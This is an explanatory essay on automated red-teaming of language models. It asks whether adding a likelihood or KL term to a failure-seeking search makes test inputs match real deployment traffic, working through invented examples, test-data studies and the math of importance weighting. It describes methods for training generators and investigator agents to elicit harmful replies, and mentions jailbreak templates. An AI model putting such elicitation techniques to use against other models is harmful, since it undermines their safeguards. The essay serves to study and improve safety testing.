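# Does a language-model likelihood term make automated red-team inputs more representative of deployment?

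## Searching for test inputs, and what makes them representative

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it fail before its users do. The failure might be an insult, a leaked phone number or bad medical advice. For years people wrote the test inputs by hand, which is slow and limits how many failures they find. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model writes a question, the model under test (the target model) replies, and a classifier labels the reply as harmful or harmless. The red-team generator is the model or other search procedure that produces the questions.

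A generator rewarded only for finding failures won't necessarily produce inputs like the ones users write. Some designs therefore also reward it for inputs that a language model scores as probable. To ask precisely whether this makes the tests more like real use, we need some ideas from software testing and a little probability.

### Search-based testing

Software testers had to find rare inputs long before chatbots existed. In a doctoral thesis, *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data*, Afshan (2013) dates the search-based approach to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976 and illustrates its value with code that runs only when the input is exactly the word LUCKY. Random guessing will almost never find that word, because even a tester who knew to try five capital letters would face nearly twelve million combinations. A search does better if it gets some indication of how wrong each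 guess was.

That indication is the fitness function, a numerical score that the search tries to improve. In *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation*, Fontes, Gay and colleagues (2021) describe a search that starts with one or more candidate inputs, scores them, uses the scores to make better candidates, and repeats until the time budget runs out, when it returns the best it has found. They advise against a plain yes-or-no score because it gives the search almost no guidance on how to improve. For an ordinary program, the usual goal is code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and the score can be quite fine-grained. If a branch runs only when some number is below 50, Afshan's fitness function rates an input that yields 60 above one that yields 900, though neither makes the branch run.

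The simplest search method is hill climbing, which makes a small change (a mutation) to the current candidate, keeps the change if the score improves, and stops when no small change raises the score. It can stop even when better candidates exist, so practical versions restart from random points or make larger changes.

Coverage is a stand-in for finding faults. As Fontes and colleagues point out, nobody can measure fault-finding directly, because nobody knows beforehand where the faults are. In red-teaming, the stand-in is a score for how bad the target model's reply is, given by a harm classifier or a second language model acting as grader.

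*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, a language-model testing tool that closely follows the old loop. It starts with a question from a public set of potentially harmful questions. A second language model rephrases the question five ways, each meant to draw out a different sort of toxic reply. The target model answers all five, and Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, scores each answer from 0 to 1. The rephrasing with the highest-scoring answer becomes the new starting point if it scores at least as high as the old one. The search stops after ten rounds (fifty tests).

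Reinforcement learning changes the generator instead of the individual input. After each batch of questions, training adjusts the generator's parameters (a policy update) to make questions like the successful ones more probable. The fitness function is then called the reward. Perez and colleagues tried this on a DeepMind chatbot. Half a million questions sampled from an untuned generator drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Of the runs they tried, this one had the weakest KL penalty, which penalizes the generator when its distribution of inputs drifts away from that of a reference model.

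The attack success rate is the share of generated inputs that make the target model fail. It rose more than tenfold in that experiment even though the chatbot did not change, so it measures the generator at least as much as the target.

### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token in view of the ones before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the likelihood of the whole text. Because the product becomes tiny very quickly, people usually work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum:

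log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Perplexity takes the average of these terms over the T tokens, changes the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity(x) = exp(−log P(x) / T)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "Where is my parcel" the probabilities 0.02, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The likelihood is 0.00002, the log-likelihood is about −10.8, and the perplexity is about 15. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. If "parcel" is replaced with "walrus", which has a probability of 0.000005, the likelihood drops to two in a billion and the perplexity rises to about 150.

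Likelihood and perplexity can rank inputs differently. An ordinary eight-word question with a perplexity of 15 has a likelihood of about 0.4 in a billion, lower than the walrus question's. Each additional word lowers the raw likelihood. Perplexity corrects for length, but it is therefore not the probability of the whole input.

The likelihood score also depends on the reference model, which supplies the probabilities, and designers choose this model differently. Corbo and colleagues trained a small one on English novels and used it to measure how likely prompts were after the search. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the score in the reward and takes it from the target model itself, so an input counts as likely if the target might have written it. Neither choice of reference model involves a record of what users send.

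### The deployment distribution

That record, if one had it, would give the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of input reaches the target model in real use. Reliability engineers have long used the same distribution, which they call the operational profile. Papers usually cite Musa (1993) for it, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) does. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models as a distribution over kinds of task, such as coding, summarizing or answering factual questions. Their central point is that reliability depends on the users, because two groups of people can get very different failure rates from identical software.

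Written out, the deployment failure rate is

F = Σₓ p(x) f(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x, where p(x) is the input's share of use and f(x) is the chance that the target model fails on it. The formula is standard. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives it as an integral for classifiers, with f equal to 1 if the classifier gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a version for discrete inputs. A chatbot usually samples its replies, so the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next, and f can take any value between 0 and 1.

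Nobody can list every prompt, so in practice evaluators sort inputs into kinds, multiply each kind's failure rate by its share of use, and add the results. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *More Agents, More Reliable?* for models that read hazard statements off web pages about chemicals. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement and failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. They assumed that single-statement substances make up 20% of use, and at that share the raw counts imply a failure rate of about 34%. If the share were 80%, the same counts would imply about 9%.

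Because p and f multiply, a failure can matter in deployment because it is common or because it is nearly certain on a rare kind of input. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) make this argument about kinds of query in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, and it is stronger at scale. A kind of query that makes up one in ten million and causes a failure half the time will almost certainly be missing from a fixed test of 10,000 queries drawn from real use, but it will cause about fifty failures in a service that answers a billion queries. This is the reason to search for failures instead of only sampling queries.

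A search, though, draws inputs from its own distribution, q, so its attack success rate is Σₓ q(x) f(x). The 3.7% and 40% that Perez and colleagues reported are values of this sum for two different choices of q, and neither is an estimate of F.

Another limitation of F is that it counts every failure equally, however severe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate reliability from safety for this reason. A system could count as reliable and still be unsafe if its frequent failures are harmless and its rare ones are catastrophic.

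### Readable, plausible, representative

Testers have several complaints about machine-made inputs that are easily confused. McMinn, Stevenson and Harman (2010), in *Reducing qualitative human oracle costs associated with automatically generated test data*, objected that inputs generated purely for coverage fit the operational profile poorly, so people take longer to check them. Making inputs quicker to check may not improve their fit to the profile. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed language "in order to be representative of failures that users may encounter", which again treats a property of sentences, being well formed, as if it were a property of the traffic users send.

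An input is readable if a person can understand it easily. Afshan gives the example of an email field, where a conventional generator might produce "f#p%F@}UM%5.\*6ZY" and a person would type something like "James@gmail.com". Afshan added a language-model score to the search to produce strings more like the second, so that people could check the results more easily.

An input is plausible if it could pass for something a person wrote to the system, which is different from being easy to read. "Please refund my Tuesday to the nearest giraffe" is readable, but a shop is unlikely to receive it. Coding assistants often receive pasted error logs, which most people find hard to read. Corbo and colleagues asked 81 people to compare prompts for fluency, which they defined as ease and clarity of reading. The raters put EvoTox's prompts a little below the original questions and well above hand-written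 jailbreak templates (stock texts for getting round a model's refusals). Ranking the prompts by perplexity gave the same order. That is decent evidence that perplexity tracks readability, although the raters agreed with one another only slightly on some of the comparisons. Perplexity can also be too low, because human writing tends to be somewhat more surprising than machine writing. Corbo and colleagues therefore treat a score close to that of human text as a better sign than a lower one.

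A set of test inputs is representative if it contains each kind of input in the same proportion as deployment does. Inspecting inputs one at a time cannot establish this.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a red-team generator has produced a batch of tests for an online pharmacy's help assistant.

| Kind of question | Share of real use | Chance of failure | Contribution to F | Share of generated set |
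|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my delivery? | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0% |
| How do I get a refund? | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0% |
| What is in this product? | 9% | 1% | 0.09% | 10% |
| Can I take these two medicines together? | 1% | 20% | 0.20% | 90% |

The generated set might include "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", "Is one glass of wine OK with these antihistamines?" and "Does this shampoo have nuts in it?" Real customers ask such questions, and a pharmacist would find nothing odd about any one of them on its own. The attack success rate on this set is about 18%, roughly forty times the deployment failure rate of 0.46%. A reward for probable text would barely change the set, because the sentences are already ordinary English and a general-purpose reference model's probabilities can't reflect the fact that only one customer in a hundred asks about combinations.

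Variety would not fix the proportions either. If each kind made up a quarter of the set, the failure rate would be 5.4%, still more than ten times too high. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) contains a related criticism, that much automated red-teaming mutates seed prompts to cover more categories and attack styles without considering whom the prompts are supposed to represent. Newer measures of realism can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how distinguishable the transcripts of an automated audit are from real deployment interactions. An audit could score well on this measure because each transcript looks realistic, and still have the wrong mix of tasks.

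The 18% is not a forecast, but the pharmacy set is still useful. Questions about combining medicines cause more than two fifths of the assistant's real failures, and the search led directly to them.

### The question, and four answers to it

A likelihood term is any part of the fitness function that rewards inputs the reference model assigns high probability, whether it is a weighted log-likelihood or a KL penalty. Does adding one bring the proportions of different kinds of input in the generated set closer to those in deployment, or does it only make each input look more like something a user wrote? What does the search stop finding when the term is added?

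Hardy and colleagues defend the likelihood term by arguing that failures on probable text are the ones most likely to come up in ordinary, well-meant use, so a search should deliberately look for them. Sceptics argue that the term only makes inputs plausible, since the reference model's probabilities are not the frequencies with which users send those inputs. Others worry more that favouring probable text may steer the search away from unusual inputs, where the rare and serious failures could be. Rahn and colleagues would instead get realism from user data, by searching over kinds of query modelled on a dataset of queries rather than over the wording of individual queries.

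## The original method: readable strings for human checkers

The likelihood term began in software testing. In *Evolving Readable String Test Inputs Using a Natural Language Model*, Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson (2013) added a language model's score to a search for test strings because they wanted to save human checkers time. They were not trying to match what users type, and they never compared the strings with users' input. Chapter 5 of Afshan's thesis describes the method in full.

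### Why checkers needed help

Running a program on thousands of generated inputs takes little effort, but someone or something still has to judge each output. Testers call this judge an oracle. Often the only oracle is a person, who reads the input, works out what the program should return and compares that with the actual output. Afshan and McMinn (2011), in *An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs*, had already described the problem for inputs such as names, countries and dates. One generated date in the thesis is 15148/26308/32447.

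Afshan first tried seeding, which starts the search from an example that a person has supplied. With seeding, people checked the results faster for 9 of 14 Java methods (named blocks of code that take inputs and usually return an output). But somebody has to supply examples for every program, whereas a language model, once trained, can score any string.

### The fitness function

The search works on one branch of the code at a time and tries to make this number as small as possible:

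fitness = AL + normalise(BD) + LM

AL, the approach level, is the number of decisions that still separated the run from the target branch's own condition. BD, the branch distance, measures how far the condition that went the wrong way was from going the right way. The formula normalise(BD) = 1 − 1.001^(−BD) scales that distance to between 0 and 1, so it never outweighs a whole approach level. LM is the new term.

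In one example, the target is a branch in toCamel, a method that turns "my\_string" into "myString". The branch runs when the method meets an underscore. AL is 1 for an empty string, because the loop over the characters never starts, and 0 for any other string. For a non-empty string, BD is the gap between a character's numerical code and the underscore's, plus 1 if they differ. The underscore has code 95, so the one-letter string "a" (code 97) has a BD of 3 and "A" (code 65) has a BD of 31. These normalise to about 0.003 and 0.031. LM stays at 1 until the search reaches the branch, so the fitness is 1.003 for "a" and 1.031 for "A", which makes "a" the better candidate.

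As soon as a string contains an underscore, AL and BD are both 0 and LM becomes

LM = 1 − score(string)

where the score is the language model's, between 0 and 1. Every string that reaches the branch now has a fitness of 1 or less, and every string that misses it has a fitness above 1. The search will never give up a string that reaches the branch for a more readable one that doesn't, so the term cannot cost coverage. The weighted and KL forms used in red-teaming have no such guarantee, because in them likelihood competes with the failure score from the start.

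The term does increase computing time. A conventional search stops at the first string that reaches the branch, but this one keeps improving the string until its budget runs out, because the score almost never gets to 1.

### Scoring a string

The reference model is a character-bigram model, which gives each character a probability that depends only on the character before it. Stevenson built it and trained it on *Moby Dick*, about 1.2 million characters of text. For a string of n characters,

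score = P(string)^(1/n)

The score is the reciprocal of perplexity, counted per character instead of per token, and so corrects for length in the same way.

For "software", Afshan prints the probabilities of the seven letter pairs, from "so" to "re". Rounded to four places, they multiply to

0.0902 × 0.1078 × 0.1787 × 0.0228 × 0.1881 × 0.1043 × 0.2275 ≈ 1.77 × 10⁻⁷

The word has eight letters, so the score is the eighth root, 0.143, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The thesis gives "0NytRV8\*" a score of 0.00047. Pairs such as "0N" don't occur in the novel, so the model estimates their probabilities from how common each character is.

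Nobody in *Moby Dick* mentions software, of course. The word scores well because its letter pairs are common in English.

The effect shows in the strings the search produced for toCamel. It generated "#qp}^bkJ';\_ir9" without the language model and "inererof\_yo" with it. The correct output for the second string, "inererofYo", is easy to see. For the first, a checker has to find the underscore, remove it, capitalise the next letter and notice that the J should become lower case. That last change is easy to miss, and Afshan's own printed answer leaves the J as a capital.

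"Inererof yo" is still nonsense. For a method that validates email addresses, the search with the language model produced "heres@pe.HALOL". Afshan concedes that the approach cannot produce real words or the names of real things. Any benefit to the checkers therefore came from strings that hardly any user would send.

### The human study

Afshan chose 17 Java methods, each simple enough to explain in a few lines, from 12 open-source projects. She used a randomised form of hill climbing to search for a single string of up to 30 characters, with 100,000 fitness evaluations for each branch. She ran the search 30 times with the language model and 30 times without it. Both versions reached every branch except one in the email validator that no input can reach.

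The checkers were crowd-workers who reported some programming experience. Each read a description of a method and then typed the output they expected for each of eight inputs, while the web page timed them. Afshan discarded the first two answers as practice and excluded anyone who got fewer than half right. That left 250 answers for each method and each kind of input.

Checking was significantly faster with the language model for 10 of the 17 methods, and significantly more accurate for 3. The average times below include wrong answers.

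| Method and its task | Seconds per input, without → with language model | Correct answers, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| encodeClassname: replace illegal characters with underscores | 40.3 → 15.1 | 74.8% → 97.2% |
| stripName: lower-case the text and remove some punctuation | 42.7 → 20.4 | 59.2% → 90.0% |
| toCamel: convert underscores to capitals | 33.6 → 16.4 | 59.2% → 90.4% |
| isGroup: look for a colon and a final semicolon | 6.8 → 6.1 | 96.8% → 95.6% |
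| capitalize: capitalise the first letter | 16.6 → 14.1 | 79.6% → 74.4% |
| validateEmail: decide whether the string is an email address | 7.5 → 9.8 | 89.6% → 72.0% |

The gains were large for methods that require a person to work through the whole string. Capitalising a word requires looking only at its first letter, and the rest can be gibberish. The time saved on Isgroup was statistically significant but less than a second.

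For the email validator, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 72% with the more readable strings. Afshan reports that accuracy did not fall significantly for any method, but the printed p-values appear to come from a test that compared correct answers with all answers instead of with wrong ones. That makes every difference look less certain than it was, including the three improvements. With 250 answers on each side, the email validator's drop is unlikely to be chance. It probably happened because people can reject random punctuation at a glance but have to think about "heres@pe.HALOL". The seeding study had a more extreme case, a method that checks chemical registry numbers. People took 43 seconds on average to check inputs grown from human examples, against 6 for the random-looking ones, probably because they have to work out the check digit when a number is in the right format.

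Even for its original purpose, the term helped with only some programs. The study is good evidence that a crude measure of likelihood can make strings easier to process.

### Did the readable strings miss faults?

Strings that are easier to check would be a poor bargain if they found fewer faults. Afshan tested for this with mutation analysis, in which "mutation" means a change to the program, not to the input. A tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault in each, for example by turning a "less than" sign into a "greater than" sign. Each faulty copy is a mutant. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test gets a different output from it than from the original program. The mutation score is the percentage killed:

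mutation score = 100 × killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill them.

The tool made no mutants for two of the 17 methods. The scores were the same with and without the language model for eleven others, and slightly lower with it for the remaining four:

| Method | Mutants | Killed without language model | Killed with language model |
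|---|---|---|---|
| translate | 137 | 126 | 114 |
| needsUrlEncoding | 153 | 133 | 126 |
| isSimpleAddress | 96 | 78 | 76 |
| stripName | 73 | 68 | 67 |

Afshan concluded that none of these differences in fault-finding was significant, but the p-values have the same flaw as before. For translate, which turns words into Pig Latin, the thesis reports a p-value of 0.6, while a test comparing killed and surviving mutants gives about 0.04. One result at that level among fifteen methods is weak evidence that the language model reduced fault-finding. Still, every difference was in the same direction, and for needsUrlEncoding the language-model set killed fewer mutants even though it contained more distinct tests (118 versus 72).

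The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a loss. Apart from the email validator, no method had more than six branches, and both sets of tests reached the same branches by design. In code that short, tests that cover every branch exercise nearly all of the code, and almost any string that reaches a changed operator will expose the change. Both sets killed every mutant for six methods, one of which had only two mutants, so those methods couldn't show a difference. Mutants of a single short method also don't imitate the faults of a large system, where one component might accept an odd character that another mishandles three steps later.

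Afshan makes a similar point in her suggestions for future work, warning that finding critical defects in large systems may depend on unnatural, arbitrary-looking inputs. She attributes a stronger claim to McMinn and colleagues, that less readable tests are more likely to reveal faults. This claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement, because it comes from a short workshop paper proposing ways to use knowledge from programmers, source code and documentation in test generation. Afshan calls for large mutation studies of how readability relates to fault-finding. She suggests putting readable tests first when checking time is short, since conventional tests might find more faults if time were unlimited.

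Besides reading speed, she gave another reason for testing with natural inputs. Citing Bozkurt and Harman, she noted that a busy tester is unlikely to pay attention to a fault if the input that reveals it rarely or never occurs in practice. This is the closest the thesis comes to arguing from real use, and it concerns which faults people find time to fix.

Later work on structured files gives some support to the warning about unnatural inputs. In *Inputs from Hell*, Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018) started with a grammar, the set of rules that defines a valid input, and counted how often sample files used each option in it. A generator that copies those frequencies makes inputs like the samples. One that inverts them, giving an option of probability p a weight proportional to 1/p, makes valid inputs as unlike the samples as possible. If the only sample is the expression 1 × (2 + 3),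 the copying generator uses only the digits 1, 2 and 3, equally often, while the inverting generator uses only the other seven digits, also equally often.

Two short JavaScript programs of the inverted kind crashed Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. Both used a legal but uncommon way of assigning several variables at once. These crashes show that uncommon inputs can expose faults, but not that they find more faults overall, because the main experiments measured which parts of the code the inputs exercised and did not count faults.

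Pavese and colleagues also treat common inputs as tests of reliability in ordinary use and uncommon inputs as tests of robustness outside it. Unlike the probabilities from a model trained on *Moby Dick*, theirs have at least some connection with use, because they come from files that people had written for the kind of program under test, although they used only five files for each grammar.

### Later work on readable inputs

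Researchers who followed up the 2013 idea mostly kept its aim but changed the measure. In *Generating Readable Unit Tests for Guava*, Daka, Campos and colleagues replaced likelihood with a model that predicts human ratings. They collected 15,669 ratings of 450 unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of code) and trained the model on 24 features of the tests, such as line width. They tried it as a tie-breaker between tests with equal coverage, as a second objective alongside coverage, and as a way to choose among alternatives after the search. People had a modest preference for the optimised tests, choosing them 59% of the time over tests with the same coverage target. In one case they favoured a longer test with a lower predicted rating because it included a clear error message.

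Alsharif, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2019), in *What Factors Make SQL Test Cases Understandable For Testers?*, used a language model similar to the 2013 one, but only after the search had finished. For each string in a database test, their tool generated 10,000 strings of the same length and kept the one with the best score, such as "Thino" for a city name. They compared this method with several others. Random strings made it harder for people to predict whether the database would reject an entry. Default values, such as zeros and empty strings, made it easier when they filled fields that did not matter to the test, because the important values stood out.

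More recently, large language models have been used to rewrite finished tests to make them more readable, as in *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024). That study compared the rewritten tests with tests written by developers, but included only models that never changed what a test did over repeated attempts.

The most direct criticism of the 2013 method, made by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests' Context-aware Inputs*, is that its language model scores strings without using the code under test. A field called "email" needs an email address and a field called "city" needs a city name, but the bigram model gives a string the same score in either field. Their tool, C3, gives a large language model the source code and comments of the method under test and has it choose what kind of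 value each input should be from a fixed list that includes email addresses, cities, dates and people's names. C3 then checks whether the inputs in a test fit.

On string inputs for 30 Java classes, two traditional generators scored 8% by this measure. A version of one of them that used C3's choices to pick its inputs scored 90%, but that result is partly circular because C3 both set the target and scored the inputs. ChatUniTest, a generator built on a large language model, scored 83% without that help. Developers' handwritten tests scored 68%, so an input can fit its field better than the ones people write, and a high score doesn't show that a set of inputs resembles theirs.

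## Ways of adding likelihood to a red-team search

Afshan's likelihood term had no effect until the search had reached its target. Likelihood has more influence in most red-teaming searches. Designers have added it in four ways: as a tie-break between inputs that already cause a failure, as a cut-off that rejects improbable inputs, as part of a weighted sum, and as a KL penalty on the generator as a whole. These methods can produce very different sets of inputs, even with the same reference model and target.

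### An invented example

Suppose a bank's help assistant receives four kinds of input. The numbers are fictional, and all inputs of one kind behave alike.

| Kind of input | Share of use | Chance of failure | Log-likelihood per token | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 70% | 0.1% | −2 | 16% |
| Lost cards | 25% | 0.4% | −3 | 23% |
| Foreign tax | 4.99% | 5% | −5 | 58% |
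| Garbled text | 0.01% | 90% | −8 | 2% |

The log-likelihoods come from a general-purpose reference model. A value of −2 per token means a perplexity of about 7, and −8 means about 3,000.

The deployment failure rate is 0.004285, or about four failures per thousand inputs. Questions about foreign tax cause 58% of those failures. Garbled text makes the assistant fail nine times out of ten, but people send it so rarely that it causes only 2% of failures. A tester who wants a set of failures that matches what users encounter therefore needs mostly foreign tax questions.

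### Tie-breaks and cut-offs

A tie-break ranks inputs by failure first and uses likelihood only to choose among those that fail. The 2013 method did the same with coverage in place of failure. A chatbot's replies to the same input vary, so the designer has to decide how often an input must fail to count as failing. If it must fail at least half the time, only garbled text qualifies, and the tie-break has no effect. If 1% is enough, tax questions qualify too, and the tie-break picks them because they are more probable. If a single failure is enough, a long enough search will end with a question about opening hours that failed once in a thousand tries.

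A cut-off discards every input whose log-likelihood is below a threshold, then searches the rest for the highest failure rate. With a threshold of −6 per token, garbled text is removed and tax questions have the highest failure rate among the remaining inputs. A threshold of −4 also removes tax questions, which leaves questions about lost cards with the highest rate. Likelihood has no effect above the threshold, so the search does not favor blander inputs among those that pass.

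### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets failure and likelihood compete directly:

score(x) = f(x) + γ ℓ(x)

Here f(x) is the chance of failure, ℓ(x) is the log-likelihood per token, and γ sets how much a more probable input can make up for a lower chance of failure. ASTPrompter's reward has this general form.

With γ at 0.1, garbled text scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, opening hours score 0.001 − 0.2 = −0.199, and tax questions score 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. Garbled text scores highest until γ reaches about 0.15, after which opening hours score highest. Tax questions never score highest.

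This happens because a weighted sum can select only kinds on the upper outer edge of a plot of failure rate against log-likelihood. The straight line from opening hours to garbled text passes through a failure rate of about 45% at a log-likelihood of −5. Tax questions, at 5%, are far below that line, so tuning γ won't produce a compromise between strange failures and harmless chatter here.

Replacing the failure rate f(x) with log f(x) changes this, and tax questions win for any γ between about 0.96 and 1.26. Another remedy is to keep the objectives separate. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell describe an earlier prompt optimiser, InstOptima, that trades off task success, prompt length and perplexity. It returns a Pareto set, meaning every prompt that no other prompt beats on all three. With failure and likelihood as the objectives, that set would contain all four kinds of bank input, including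 the tax questions, but would not show how common the tax questions are.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty applies to the generator's whole distribution of inputs, π, instead of to one input at a time. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

where R(x) is the reward for input x and π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability for it. The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the generator favours inputs that the reference model considers improbable. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

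A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into a reward for inputs with high log-likelihood and a bonus for entropy, or spread. A KL penalty is therefore a weighted sum plus an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, an optimal generator would produce only its single highest-scoring input.

The optimum has an exact formula. Define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

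where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log π_ref(x) + β log Z. Putting this into J(π) cancels the reference model's terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π\*(x) )

β log Z does not depend on the generator. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between the generator and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So the best generator is π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) contains this argument with β set to 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short proof for any β.

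In words, the optimum is the reference distribution with each input's probability multiplied by exp(R(x)/β) and then rescaled. Even a perfect reference model doesn't make the result representative, because the multiplication tilts it towards failure. In the bank example, let π_ref equal the true deployment shares, let the reward be the failure rate, and set β to 0.1:

| Kind of input | Share of use | Multiplier | Share of generated set | Importance weight |
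|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 70% | 1.01 | 38.0% | 1.84 |
| Lost cards | 25% | 1.04 | 14.0% | 1.79 |
| Foreign tax | 4.99% | 1.65 | 4.4% | 1.13 |
| Garbled text | 0.01% | 8,103 | 43.6% | 0.00023 |

About 44% of the generated inputs are garbled text, compared with one in ten thousand deployment inputs. Tax questions, the main source of deployment failures, make up a slightly smaller share of the generated inputs than of deployment inputs. The attack success rate is about 40%, more than ninety times the deployment failure rate.

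The result is also very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts garbled text to under 1% of the set, and lowering β to 0.05 increases it to 99.98%. Tax questions make up at most about 6.5% of the set at any value of β.

### Undoing the tilt

Since the tilt has a known formula, a tester can correct for it. The importance weight of an input is its deployment probability divided by its probability under the search:

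w(x) = p(x) / π\*(x)

Multiplying each result by its weight before averaging gives

Σ π\*(x) w(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = F

In the example, the four kinds contribute 0.0007, 0.001, 0.002495 and 0.00009, which add up to 0.004285, the correct deployment failure rate. When π_ref equals the deployment distribution, the weight is Z exp(−R(x)/β). Z is usually unknown, but it cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests.

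A KL-penalised search can in principle be used to find failures and then estimate how often they happen. A search that returns only its single best input provides no comparable distribution of inputs to correct for such an estimate.

The correction removes only the tilt that the search added, so it can't fix a reference model with the wrong proportions. Suppose the reference model's shares for the four kinds were 40%, 30%, 25% and 5%. Cancelling the exponential factor would then give the failure rate under those shares, 5.9%, which is nearly fourteen times the true rate. To get the true rate, a tester would already need to know p(x), the deployment distribution.

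In this example, the reweighted estimate also needs about 38% more tests than direct sampling from deployment to reach the same precision, because over two fifths of the tests go to garbled text, which accounts for 2% of the failures. Estimators built for rare failures use a tilt chosen to avoid this waste.

### Likelihood as a prior over prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from the failure instead of the input. They pick a behaviour y, such as a particular harmful sentence, and train a second model, the investigator, to write prompts x that make the target produce it. Their objective has three parts:

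average of log p_m(y | x) + β₁ × entropy + β₂ × average of log p_m(x)

Here p_m stands for the target model's probabilities. The first part rewards prompts that lead to the behaviour, the second rewards variety, and the third is a likelihood term with the target as its reference model.

When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is the KL form with R(x) = log p_m(y | x) and β = 1. Taking the exponential of a logarithm gives back the original number, so the optimum is proportional to p_m(x) p_m(y | x). By Bayes' rule, that is the posterior distribution p_m(x | y), the probability of each prompt given that the behaviour occurred. The likelihood term plays the part of the prior, which is how probable each prompt was before anyone knew about the behaviour. (Confusingly, statisticians use the word "likelihood" for the other factor, p_m(y | x).)

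The proportions would be right if the prior were the deployment distribution, because the posterior would then be p(x) f(x) / F, each input's share of real failures. For the bank, these shares are 16%, 23%, 58% and 2%, as in the last column of the first table. The KL-penalised generator whose output was 44% garbled text also had the deployment distribution as its reference model, so the whole difference comes from the reward. A reward of log f(x) with β = 1 multiplies each input's share by its failure rate, which raises garbled text relative to tax questions by a factor of 18. A reward of f(x) with β = 0.1 raises it by a factor of about 4,900.

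Li and colleagues used the target model as the prior, rather than a deployment distribution. The posterior therefore describes which prompts would probably have preceded a given reply if the target had written both. Those prompts need not resemble what users type.

Their working settings also depart from the exact posterior. In an experiment on ordinary web text, they set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes the ideal distribution proportional to p_m(x)^(1/6) p_m(y | x)^(5/3). The sixth root flattens the prior so much that a prompt a million times less probable than another still gets one-tenth of its prior weight.

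Training with equal weights often collapsed into prompts telling the target to repeat the desired text. To increase variety, training ran in several rounds, each of which penalised the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds had found. On 50 harmful requests, the first round and the combined rounds both succeeded 98% of the time, but the entropy of the prompts rose from 0.3 in the first round to 2.1 in the combined rounds.

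The investigator for these requests was first trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Replacing WildChat with a synthetic collection did not change the investigator's success rate against the original target, but its success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to zero. Li and colleagues warn that WildChat may include attacks written by people. The drop may come from losing those attacks rather than ordinary user language. They did not measure how closely the finished prompts resembled users' inputs.

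### What drives the numbers

Garbled text dominates the KL example because it is rare and almost certain to fail, and because exp(f/β) grows quickly with f. If garbled text failed 10% of the time instead of 90%, the same generator would produce it about three times in ten thousand.

The example also assumes that the reward is the true failure rate. A real search has only a grader's score, and the exponential magnifies the grader's mistakes too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that toxicity classifiers give gibberish random scores of around 0.2 to 0.3. With β at 0.1, a spurious score of 0.25 makes an input about twelve times as probable.

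The example also simplifies by treating all inputs of a kind as identical. A real search would look for the worst wording within each kind, and some tax questions are much more probable than others. The log-likelihoods in the example are also not logarithms of the shares of use, because a kind's share is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of differently worded inputs, each very improbable on its own.

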